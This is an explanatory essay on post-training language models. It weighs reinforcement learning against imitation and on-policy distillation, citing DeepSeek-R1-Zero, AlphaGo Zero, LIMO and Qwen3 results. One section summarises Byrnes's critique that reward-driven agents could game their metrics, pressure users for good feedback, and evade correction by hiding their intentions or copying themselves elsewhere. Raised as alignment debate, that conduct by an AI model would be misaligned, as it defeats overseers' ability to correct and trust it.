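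$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a\log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v$ is the network's prediction of $z$. $p_a$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$, and $q_a$ is the probability the search gives it. The last term keeps the weights small. The middle term has the same form as the SFT loss, with the program's own search providing the demonstrations. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned its moves by copying the search, but those moves improved as the network improved, and the game results kept the search directed at winning.

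In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outplayed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. This score exaggerates the effect of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that one architectural change added over 600 Elo points and another about 600 more. A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning three games in four.

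Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the training signal. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. They also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but also human games and hand-built features. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11, with a rating of 5,185 to Master's 4,858. Human data was unnecessary in Go and probably a handicap, but a program that used it could still become superhuman, as Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0.

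Go suits this method unusually well because a program can simulate the game exactly and the rules decide the winner. Each game also has a winner and a loser, so even random play gives the learner a success and a failure to compare. By contrast, random strings of tokens would almost never contain a correct proof.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The nearest equivalent in language models starts from a pretrained model instead. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek made by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the reward came from fixed rules. Some checked the result, by matching the final answer or running the code, and others checked that the model had marked off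 its reasoning in the required format.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The score reached 86.7% when the model's most common answer across many samples was the one graded. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a score of 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model from the same base, though the two models' training differed in more than the use of demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how R1-Zero's answers also grew longer and how it began to go back over its own work, often after a word such as "wait". DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of this in post-training, although people do correct themselves in the kind of text used for pretraining.

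The reward covered only correctness and format, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the model's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek alternated SFT with RL to train the released model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can improve greatly at checkable problems without demonstrations in post-training. This doesn't mean that reward can replace imitation altogether, because pretraining is imitation of human text, and it left the base model able to solve about one AIME problem in six. If every problem had that success rate, 93% of groups of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer. There is a separate dispute about whether RL then adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

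### Who supplies the reward

Most of what people want from a language model can't be checked against known answers, so someone has to decide what to reward. Even when known answers exist, people choose the skills in advance and build training environments to teach them, as Patel observes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

Silver and Sutton want to replace human judgements of an action with measurements of its consequences, which they call grounded rewards. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it prejudges the cake, and an agent trained on such ratings can't discover recipes that the expert underrates. A person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. Other grounded rewards include exam results, resting heart rate and the strength of a new material.

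To let users steer the agent, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the combination. With $\phi$ for the adjustable settings of the reward function, the scheme has two levels:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\text{user feedback}]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi(\text{measured signals})]$$

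In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will consist of RL agents, but objects that nobody knows a reward that would make such an agent safe. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of reward signals doesn't help if every available combination leads a sufficiently capable agent to behave dangerously.

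Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a revised reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes accepts that stopping an agent, changing its reward and retraining it works well today, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer. He also thinks kindness in a language model is more trustworthy than kindness in a pure RL agent, because the language model inherited it from human text.

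The disagreement is about whether the agent can control the user's feedback, for example by frightening or flattering the user. R1-Zero doesn't test this, because a model can't influence a maths answer key. A better test would give an agent some influence over its own feedback and measure whether adjustments to the reward fix it before the agent learns to exploit it. Silver and Sutton do not specify their reward function in enough detail to run this test, and Byrnes argues from examples rather than a proof that covers every combination.

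### Sutton's doubt about RL on language models

Sutton himself doesn't regard models like R1-Zero as a vindication. When Patel mentioned language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton granted that they had the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning. In his view, a program can compute what follows from a set of assumptions, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions by acting.

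He also doubted that starting from human knowledge was wise. He saw no reason in principle why it had to fail, but said it always had in practice, because researchers become attached to that knowledge and then lose to methods that make better use of computation. This is hard to reconcile with the essay he had published with Silver a few months earlier, which presents AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work, both of which started from human data, as signs that the shift to experience may already have begun.

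Sutton's standard also requires an agent to keep learning throughout its life. A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from a user's unexpected reply. This is an argument for continual learning more than for reward, because a model trained by RL and then frozen has the same limitation. R1-Zero, for example, learned from reward on short problems its developers selected, and it stopped learning when training ended.

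## The case for imitation as the basis

Replying to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel accepted his point that copying people isn't the same as learning what is true. He cared more about whether copying people helps a model learn from real tests afterwards, and he thought it obviously did. In his view, nobody could have used RL from scratch to train the models that won Olympiad gold or wrote whole working applications. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar view as mainstream, in which SFT provides basic reasoning behaviours and RL refines them.

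### The first reward

Simple arithmetic supports Patel's point. A network with random weights picks tokens roughly evenly from its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would write any particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. R1-Zero's base model, by contrast, could already solve some AIME problems, so RL had successes to reinforce from the first step.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and that neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. RL began to work at 32 billion weights and above, and DeepSeek concluded that RL needs a sufficiently large model. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its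 ordinary post-trained version. It also predates the first reasoning models, so its training text couldn't have included their worked solutions.

In the interview, Patel made a similar argument about people. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that a skill such as hunting seals in the Arctic has too many steps for anyone to reason out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. The analogy is also loose because, as Patel noted, evolution produced people who learn from reward and can also imitate, whereas developers start with a model that imitates and add reward later.

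Patel's claim is also modest, because he expects that a method with no initial knowledge will probably one day outperform everything trained on human text. He compares that text to fossil fuels, which will run out but took the economy from water wheels to solar panels. He and Sutton therefore disagree mainly about whether human text is a useful step towards such a method or a distraction.

### How much one attempt teaches

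Patel also complains that a model learns little from a reward for the outcome, even if the attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A right-or-wrong result carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each result carries about 0.011 bits on average.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, so it received about 5.3 million correct-or-incorrect judgments, which contain at most two-thirds of a megabyte of information. That is surprisingly little feedback for such a large improvement in mathematics, and one natural explanation is that pretraining had already supplied most of the necessary knowledge.

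AlphaGo Zero weakens that inference. It started from random moves, and its 4.9 million game results carried about the same number of bits. However, its search also supplied a target for every move, and GRPO has no equivalent. A model can therefore learn a lot from a small amount of reward if another source supplies the detail, and for a language model that source is mostly pretraining.

### Is imitation a kind of RL?

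Patel also denied that the two methods are fundamentally different. He described imitation as RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

Suppose a model in state $s$ samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstrated token $a^*$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is simply the probability it gives to $a^*$, and the gradient of that probability is

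$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$$

SFT follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$, without the factor $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$ that multiplies it in one-token RL. In the prime number example, the model gives the demonstrated answer C a probability of 0.15, so every push under RL is 0.15 times the push under SFT. C gets +0.1275 under RL instead of +0.85, and A gets −0.075 instead of −0.50.

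The directions match, so Patel's description is nearly right for a single prompt. Across a dataset, however, the extra factor makes one-token RL learn mostly from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Like other RL, it barely changes the probability of a token the model almost never writes. The comparison therefore fails in the case Patel's larger argument depends on, where imitation gives a model an ability it lacked.

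Dividing the reward by the model's probability removes the difference. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the result for whole answers. Start with the SFT gradient for one demonstration $y^*$ and write it as a sum over all possible answers, using an indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

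Then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability of that answer. The sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This has the form of the policy gradient, with the fraction as the reward. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training with both objectives reduces to RL, and that techniques developed for one may work for the other.

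The second conclusion is useful, but the first goes too far. The model produces the demonstration with probability $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ and gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ when it does, so its average reward is always 1. SFT can't raise this average, however well the model learns to copy. The two gradients are equal only at the current weights, with the reward held fixed during the update. Wu and colleagues themselves call the RL reading "solely" a theoretical lens.

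The identity also leaves out two things that Sutton considers essential. The indicator compares one text with another, so nothing scores the consequences of an answer. The states are the demonstrator's as well. Although the average runs over the model's own samples, every sample except the demonstration gets a weight of zero. In the one-token version, the training program discards the model's guess and puts the demonstrator's token into the context, so the guess never affects a later state. (How much this matters over a long output is a separate dispute.)

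Wu and colleagues consider the division by probability a flaw because it produces very large updates for unlikely answers. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. This turns SFT into the one-token RL described above. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged accuracy over five sets of problems.

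| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

DFT beat SFT by the widest margins on the three models specialised in mathematics. This is expected if DFT works by relying on what a model has already learned. It would probably do worse with a firm's internal documents, where the important tokens are ones to which the model assigns low probability.

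### A thousand examples

Several experiments suggest that a model needs very few demonstrations if pretraining has prepared it well. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without RL. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles and wrote or selected the other 250 by hand. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RL on human feedback, and 43% of the time against GPT-4.

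This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. Ratings by crowd workers are a weak test of this, since raters can prefer an answer for its format alone. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's examples with 1,000 task-specific examples, either of school mathematics or of questions that need several steps. The task-specific examples produced far better results on those tasks, so even a small dataset can do more than teach a chat style.

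Two projects in 2025 extended the idea to hard mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and removed any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions that needed long reasoning. A Gemini model supplied the reasoning and answers. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers made the model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop.

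In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions, with solutions from people and several models. They also trained it on two much larger datasets.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
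| LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the two projects' scores for the untrained model differ by ten points, so small gaps mean little. But the gains are too large to dismiss, and they don't look like overfitting to familiar tests. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) tested LIMO and a successor to s1 on questions from a different, much harder mathematics exam and found that they generalised about as well as other public models.

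The best evidence that pretraining matters is that an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, scored 10.0% on AIME after Ye and colleagues trained it on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of weights as the newer model, but saw less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that modern models already contain the ability to reason, and that a few good demonstrations are enough to bring it out. Both Qwen models had also been through their developer's post-training, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

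The content of the demonstrations seems to matter less than one might expect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong solutions in their data, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. The models may be copying a way of working, such as writing at length and checking each step. In LIMO, models trained on the best-organised solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst-organised.

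All this supports imitation as the basis, because pretraining is imitation too. But it leaves SFT the smaller role of drawing out what the model can already do, which is close to the role some researchers give RL.

### Copying a stronger model

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports a direct comparison of imitation and reward, using two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained the other with SFT alone, on 800,000 samples generated with the DeepSeek-R1 model.

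| Test | RL on the base model | SFT on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The model trained by imitation scored higher than the one trained with RL on every test. That result depends partly on how well the RL was done. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a version of the same base model trained with a later RL recipe averaged 93.6% on a different set of tests, while the version trained on R1's answers averaged 91.4%.

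Advocates of reward can reply more strongly that R1 was itself trained by RL. On this account, the comparison shows that copying the results of RL on a large model is better than repeating RL on a small one. DeepSeek interprets it similarly, calling this kind of copying economical and effective but saying that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

The same reply applies to much of the small-data evidence. Some of LIMO's solutions came from R1, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the successor to s1 replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT on data from an RL-tuned model generalised much better than SFT on data from Qwen3-14B, though neither matched RL. SFT on a mixture of the two, with the same total number of answers, did better than RL, but part of that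 mixture came from the RL-tuned model.

Patel's side can add that R1 itself started from a pretrained model. Without RL, DeepSeek would still have had a useful model, though one much weaker at mathematics.

A fairer test of SFT against RL would use demonstrations from people, or from models that had never been trained on reward. The demonstrations would have to include the wrong turns and checks that R1 writes out, and the comparison would have to count the cost of producing them. Training on NuminaMath's solutions made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct worse, but Ye and colleagues blame the lack of selection for quality. When they graded solutions themselves, they sorted by quality rather than by author, so their results don't show how far good human demonstrations alone could take a model.

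## The view that training on the model's own outputs matters most

DeepSeek's comparison of RL and SFT on Qwen2.5-32B varied both the training signal and the source of the text. The RL copy learned from a reward on text it wrote itself, while the SFT copy learned from example tokens written by R1. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to who wrote the training text. Nie separates the source of the states, meaning who wrote the text the model is continuing, from the source of the signal, which determines how the next token should change. A teacher model can supply the signal on its own text or on the student's. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on answers the teacher wrote is ordinary imitation, while doing so on answers the student wrote corrects the student in states it actually reaches.

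The thesis is that the source of the states a model trains on can matter as much as the form of the training signal, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. Unlike the other two views, this one predicts that a student could outperform its teacher. A teacher may do badly partly because its own early tokens make the rest of its output harder to get right. A student that learns from the teacher's signal at states the student itself reaches could avoid this problem.

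Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, also find it too coarse to describe SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. They instead divide post-training by whether it draws out an existing ability or creates a new one.

### A test with a damaged teacher

Nie tested the prediction on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model. The target task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two general tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, measured side effects. One SFT run was mild, and another used five passes over the data at a high learning rate to damage the model deliberately. Each resulting model then served as a teacher. The student wrote part of an answer, the teacher continued it for a short stretch, and the student trained on the continuation.

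| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Damaging SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Student of the damaged model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student of the damaged model beat its teacher on all three tests, as Nie predicted. But the experiment never trained the base model on answers the damaged model wrote by itself. Without that comparison, the student may have beaten its teacher only because its training left it close to the undamaged starting point. Its GSM8K score was 1.8 points above the starting model's, and even on the full test of 1,319 problems, a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

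Two other results count against a strong version of the view. Mild SFT used only off-policy states and still beat on-policy RL on GSM8K by four points. Nie also tried a version in which all the states came from the student and the teacher advised on just the next token at each one, but it scored only 4.0%. In the version that worked, every state after the first in a continuation includes text from the teacher.

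A better test would keep the teacher, the loss and the number of tokens fixed, and change only the source of the answers. Repeating it with a reward in place of the teacher would show whether the source of the answers or the kind of training signal matters more.

### How on-policy distillation works

Nie's student is an example of on-policy distillation, the method that fits the third view most closely. Thinking Machines describes the usual form, which builds on ordinary RL code:

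1. The student samples an answer and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each of those same tokens. The teacher writes nothing, so a single pass through its network covers the whole answer.
3. The training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's reward.
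4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable.
5. The student samples new answers with its new weights.

With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The reward is averaged over the student's own samples, so its expected value at each state is the negative of the reverse KL from student to teacher. Thinking Machines points out that in RL code with a KL penalty, replacing the reference model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

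The table uses the prime number example again, with a teacher that strongly prefers the two right answers, B and C. The last column shows the push from forward KL at the same state, for comparison.

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Reward if sampled | Expected push (reverse KL) | Push (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 | +0.48 | +0.30 |
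| C (right) | 0.15 | 0.34 | +0.82 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Both right answers become more likely, whereas SFT on a single demonstration of C made B less likely. The signal also contains more detail than a verifier's 1 or 0, because it depends on how strongly the teacher prefers each answer.

In a longer answer, the rewards can also locate a mistake. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because they melt. A small Qwen3 model treated it as arithmetic. A larger model, acting as teacher, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A verifier would have rejected the final answer without locating the error.

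This form of the method credits each token only with its own reward, so the update ignores the token's effect on later states, which both sides of the older dispute accept. An exact gradient of the reverse KL for the whole answer would credit each token with its own reward plus all the later ones, $\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}$. Thinking Machines tried giving some weight to later rewards and saw no improvement.

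### From MiniLLM to Qwen3

Distillation predates language models of this kind. In its classical form, a small student network learns to match a large teacher network's probabilities instead of a single correct label. In 2016, Kim and Rush introduced a version for text that trained the student on whole sequences from the teacher, which is SFT with a model as the demonstrator.

Song and Zheng trace on-policy distillation of language models to two methods from 2023. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse KL over the whole answer, so it accounts for each token's effect on later ones. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer choose what fraction of the training answers the student writes and which divergence to minimise. These choices are independent, so a developer can use forward KL on the student's text or reverse KL on the teacher's.

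Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) made the method much better known. Qwen's largest models went through four stages of SFT and RL. The six smaller ones skipped these stages and learned from the larger ones, first by copying their answers and then by on-policy distillation. The team also compared on-policy distillation with RL on the model with 8 billion weights, starting both from the same version of the model and using only mathematics and programming prompts.

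| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Off-policy distillation, then RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL with a tenth of the computing time. It also raised pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024, while RL left it unchanged. But the exam has only 30 problems, so that rise amounts to one more problem solved.

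This table is evidence that the training signal matters a great deal. Advocates of on-policy data often cite it, but it doesn't support their main claim, because both continuations trained on the student's own answers. They differed in the signal, which was a reward in one and a teacher's probabilities in the other. The 1,800 hours also exclude training the teacher, which had itself been through RL.

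### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with more SFT, which comes closer to testing whether it matters which states the model trains on. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. The resulting model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts.

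Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolation that SFT would reach 70% with about 2 million prompts, five times as many as it had used. The score had been rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the estimate assumes that this trend would continue.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Teacher computation | Student computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts (the starting point) | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
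| SFT on 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | About 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation from the starting point | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On these figures, measured in floating-point operations, on-policy distillation takes about one-ninth as much compute as SFT if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the developer has to generate them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolated SFT row. For RL, Thinking Machines relied on Qwen's published result and estimated that it took about as much compute as the extrapolated SFT.

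The comparison also changes the teacher and the loss along with the states. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers, while the teacher in the second stage was Qwen3-8B, which Thinking Machines found worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B (the compute figures assume the larger model). The loss switched from forward to reverse KL. A good enough teacher also seems able to make up for off-policy states. Thinking Machines mentions that a Qwen3 model of the same size reached 86% after DeepSeek trained it on answers from an updated R1. That is well above both on-policy results, though DeepSeek didn't specify the number of prompts.

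### One score per answer or one per token

Thinking Machines attributes much of the saving to the amount of feedback per answer. An RL reward gives a fixed amount however long the answer is, whereas a teacher that scores every token gives more feedback on longer answers.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. On-policy distillation matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for RL. It used about 50 to 100 times less computation overall, partly because distillation works on shorter, unfinished answers and smaller batches. This experiment is cleaner than the replication because both models started from the same weights and trained on their own text.

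The saving is large but much smaller than the number of tokens in a long answer, as one would expect if most tokens carry little information. Where the student and teacher already agree, the reward is near zero, and the useful signal comes from a few tokens, like those that sent the ice cube answer wrong. The reward also measures agreement with the teacher, so it points toward the right answer only as far as the teacher is right. A verifier's single bit is less detailed, but it can mark an answer wrong even when every model involved favors it.

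In a related experiment, Thinking Machines trained the student on a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 answers over 20 training steps and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. RL on one prompt often ends with the model memorising the answer. Here the teacher supplied a target for every step of each attempt, so the student could still learn something new from repeated attempts at the same problem.

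In Thinking Machines' interpretation, RL spends most of its computation searching for a strategy that works, and distillation quickly passes the strategy on once some model has found it. On that reading, the 50-to-100-fold saving applies to the second model that learns a skill, because the strategy still has to be found through search when the first model learns it.

### Training on filtered answers

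Some methods use the model's own text without a separate teacher. The simplest is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or SFT on the answers that pass a check. It amounts to RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers drop out of the policy gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J=p(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\middle|\,y\text{ correct}\right]$$

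where $p(x)$ is the model's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly. SFT on the kept answers follows the same expectation without the factor $p(x)$. In the prime number example, a sample of 20 answers might contain nine correct ones, six B and three C. Training on these nine pushes B by +0.37, C by +0.18, A by −0.50 and D by −0.05. Each figure is the earlier push from reward divided by 0.45, the model's chance of being right.

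Filtered SFT has no negative examples, so wrong answers become less likely only because right ones become more likely. With fresh samples this makes no difference on average, but it does in a small batch. Suppose B and C are both correct, and the model samples four answers that all turn out to be B. GRPO learns nothing from this group. Filtered SFT pushes B up by 0.70 and C down by 0.15, only because B happened to be sampled and C did not.

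The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a practical use of training on a model's own outputs. After RL had taught the large model to reason at length, the team used SFT to add a mode that answers immediately. To preserve its reasoning ability, they included filtered reasoning examples that the RL-trained model had written itself. The 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score fell only from 83.8% to 81.9%.

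Answers sampled from a model are on-policy only until its weights change. When Thinking Machines ran SFT on a model's own unfiltered answers, the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate.

### Self-distillation

SFT on filtered answers needs a verifier, and ordinary on-policy distillation needs a stronger model. Self-distillation needs neither. Song and Zheng describe a family of methods from 2026 in which a single model plays both roles. As teacher, it sees extra material such as a worked solution or feedback, and as student it sees only the prompt. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), by Shenfeld and colleagues, the extra material is a demonstration. With $c$ for the demonstration, the basic reward for a token is

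$$r_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ without a subscript is the teacher's copy of the model. The student writes the answer, and its tokens gain or lose probability depending on how plausible they look to a copy that has read the demonstration.

The target comes from the model's own predictions after it reads the demonstration, not from the demonstration itself. Suppose a model reads a worked answer explaining why 13 is prime, then gives a probability of 0.55 to C (13), 0.40 to B (11), 0.04 to A and 0.01 to the other wrong answer. The expected push on B is then +0.40, compared with −0.30 under SFT on the same demonstration. The push is positive because the model has used the demonstration to work out what makes an answer right, and 11 is also prime.

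SDFT therefore complicates the dispute over signals, because it gets its information from demonstrations, as in imitation, but its states from the student, as in RL. Its claimed advantage in retaining old skills is part of the dispute about forgetting. The method works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. If adding the demonstration doesn't improve the model's answers, the teacher's answers are no better than the student's, and the student can't improve by learning from them.

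### Developers' use of the method in 2026

Qwen used on-policy distillation to make small models cheaply. By 2026, developers were also applying it to their largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that learned from more than ten specialist teachers. DeepSeek trained each specialist separately, in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, with SFT and then GRPO. A single student then wrote answers to prompts from all the fields and minimised a weighted sum of reverse KLs to the specialists:

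$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The student is meant to learn mathematics from the mathematics specialist and coding from the coding specialist. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the drop in performance from averaging the specialists' parameters or running RL on all fields together.

The Chinese company Z.ai used the final stage of training its model GLM-5 to restore lost skills. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model went through several RL stages with different goals, and later stages eroded skills learned in earlier ones. In the final stage, the saved models from the end of each earlier stage became teachers, and the student answered prompts from those teachers' training sets. Because each token's reward came directly from the teacher, the developers no longer needed to sample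 a large group of answers per prompt, as they would with GRPO.

Thinking Machines had tried a small version of this repair in 2025. SFT on a mixture of company documents and chat raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought instruction following back up to 83%, and the score on the documents rose to 41%.

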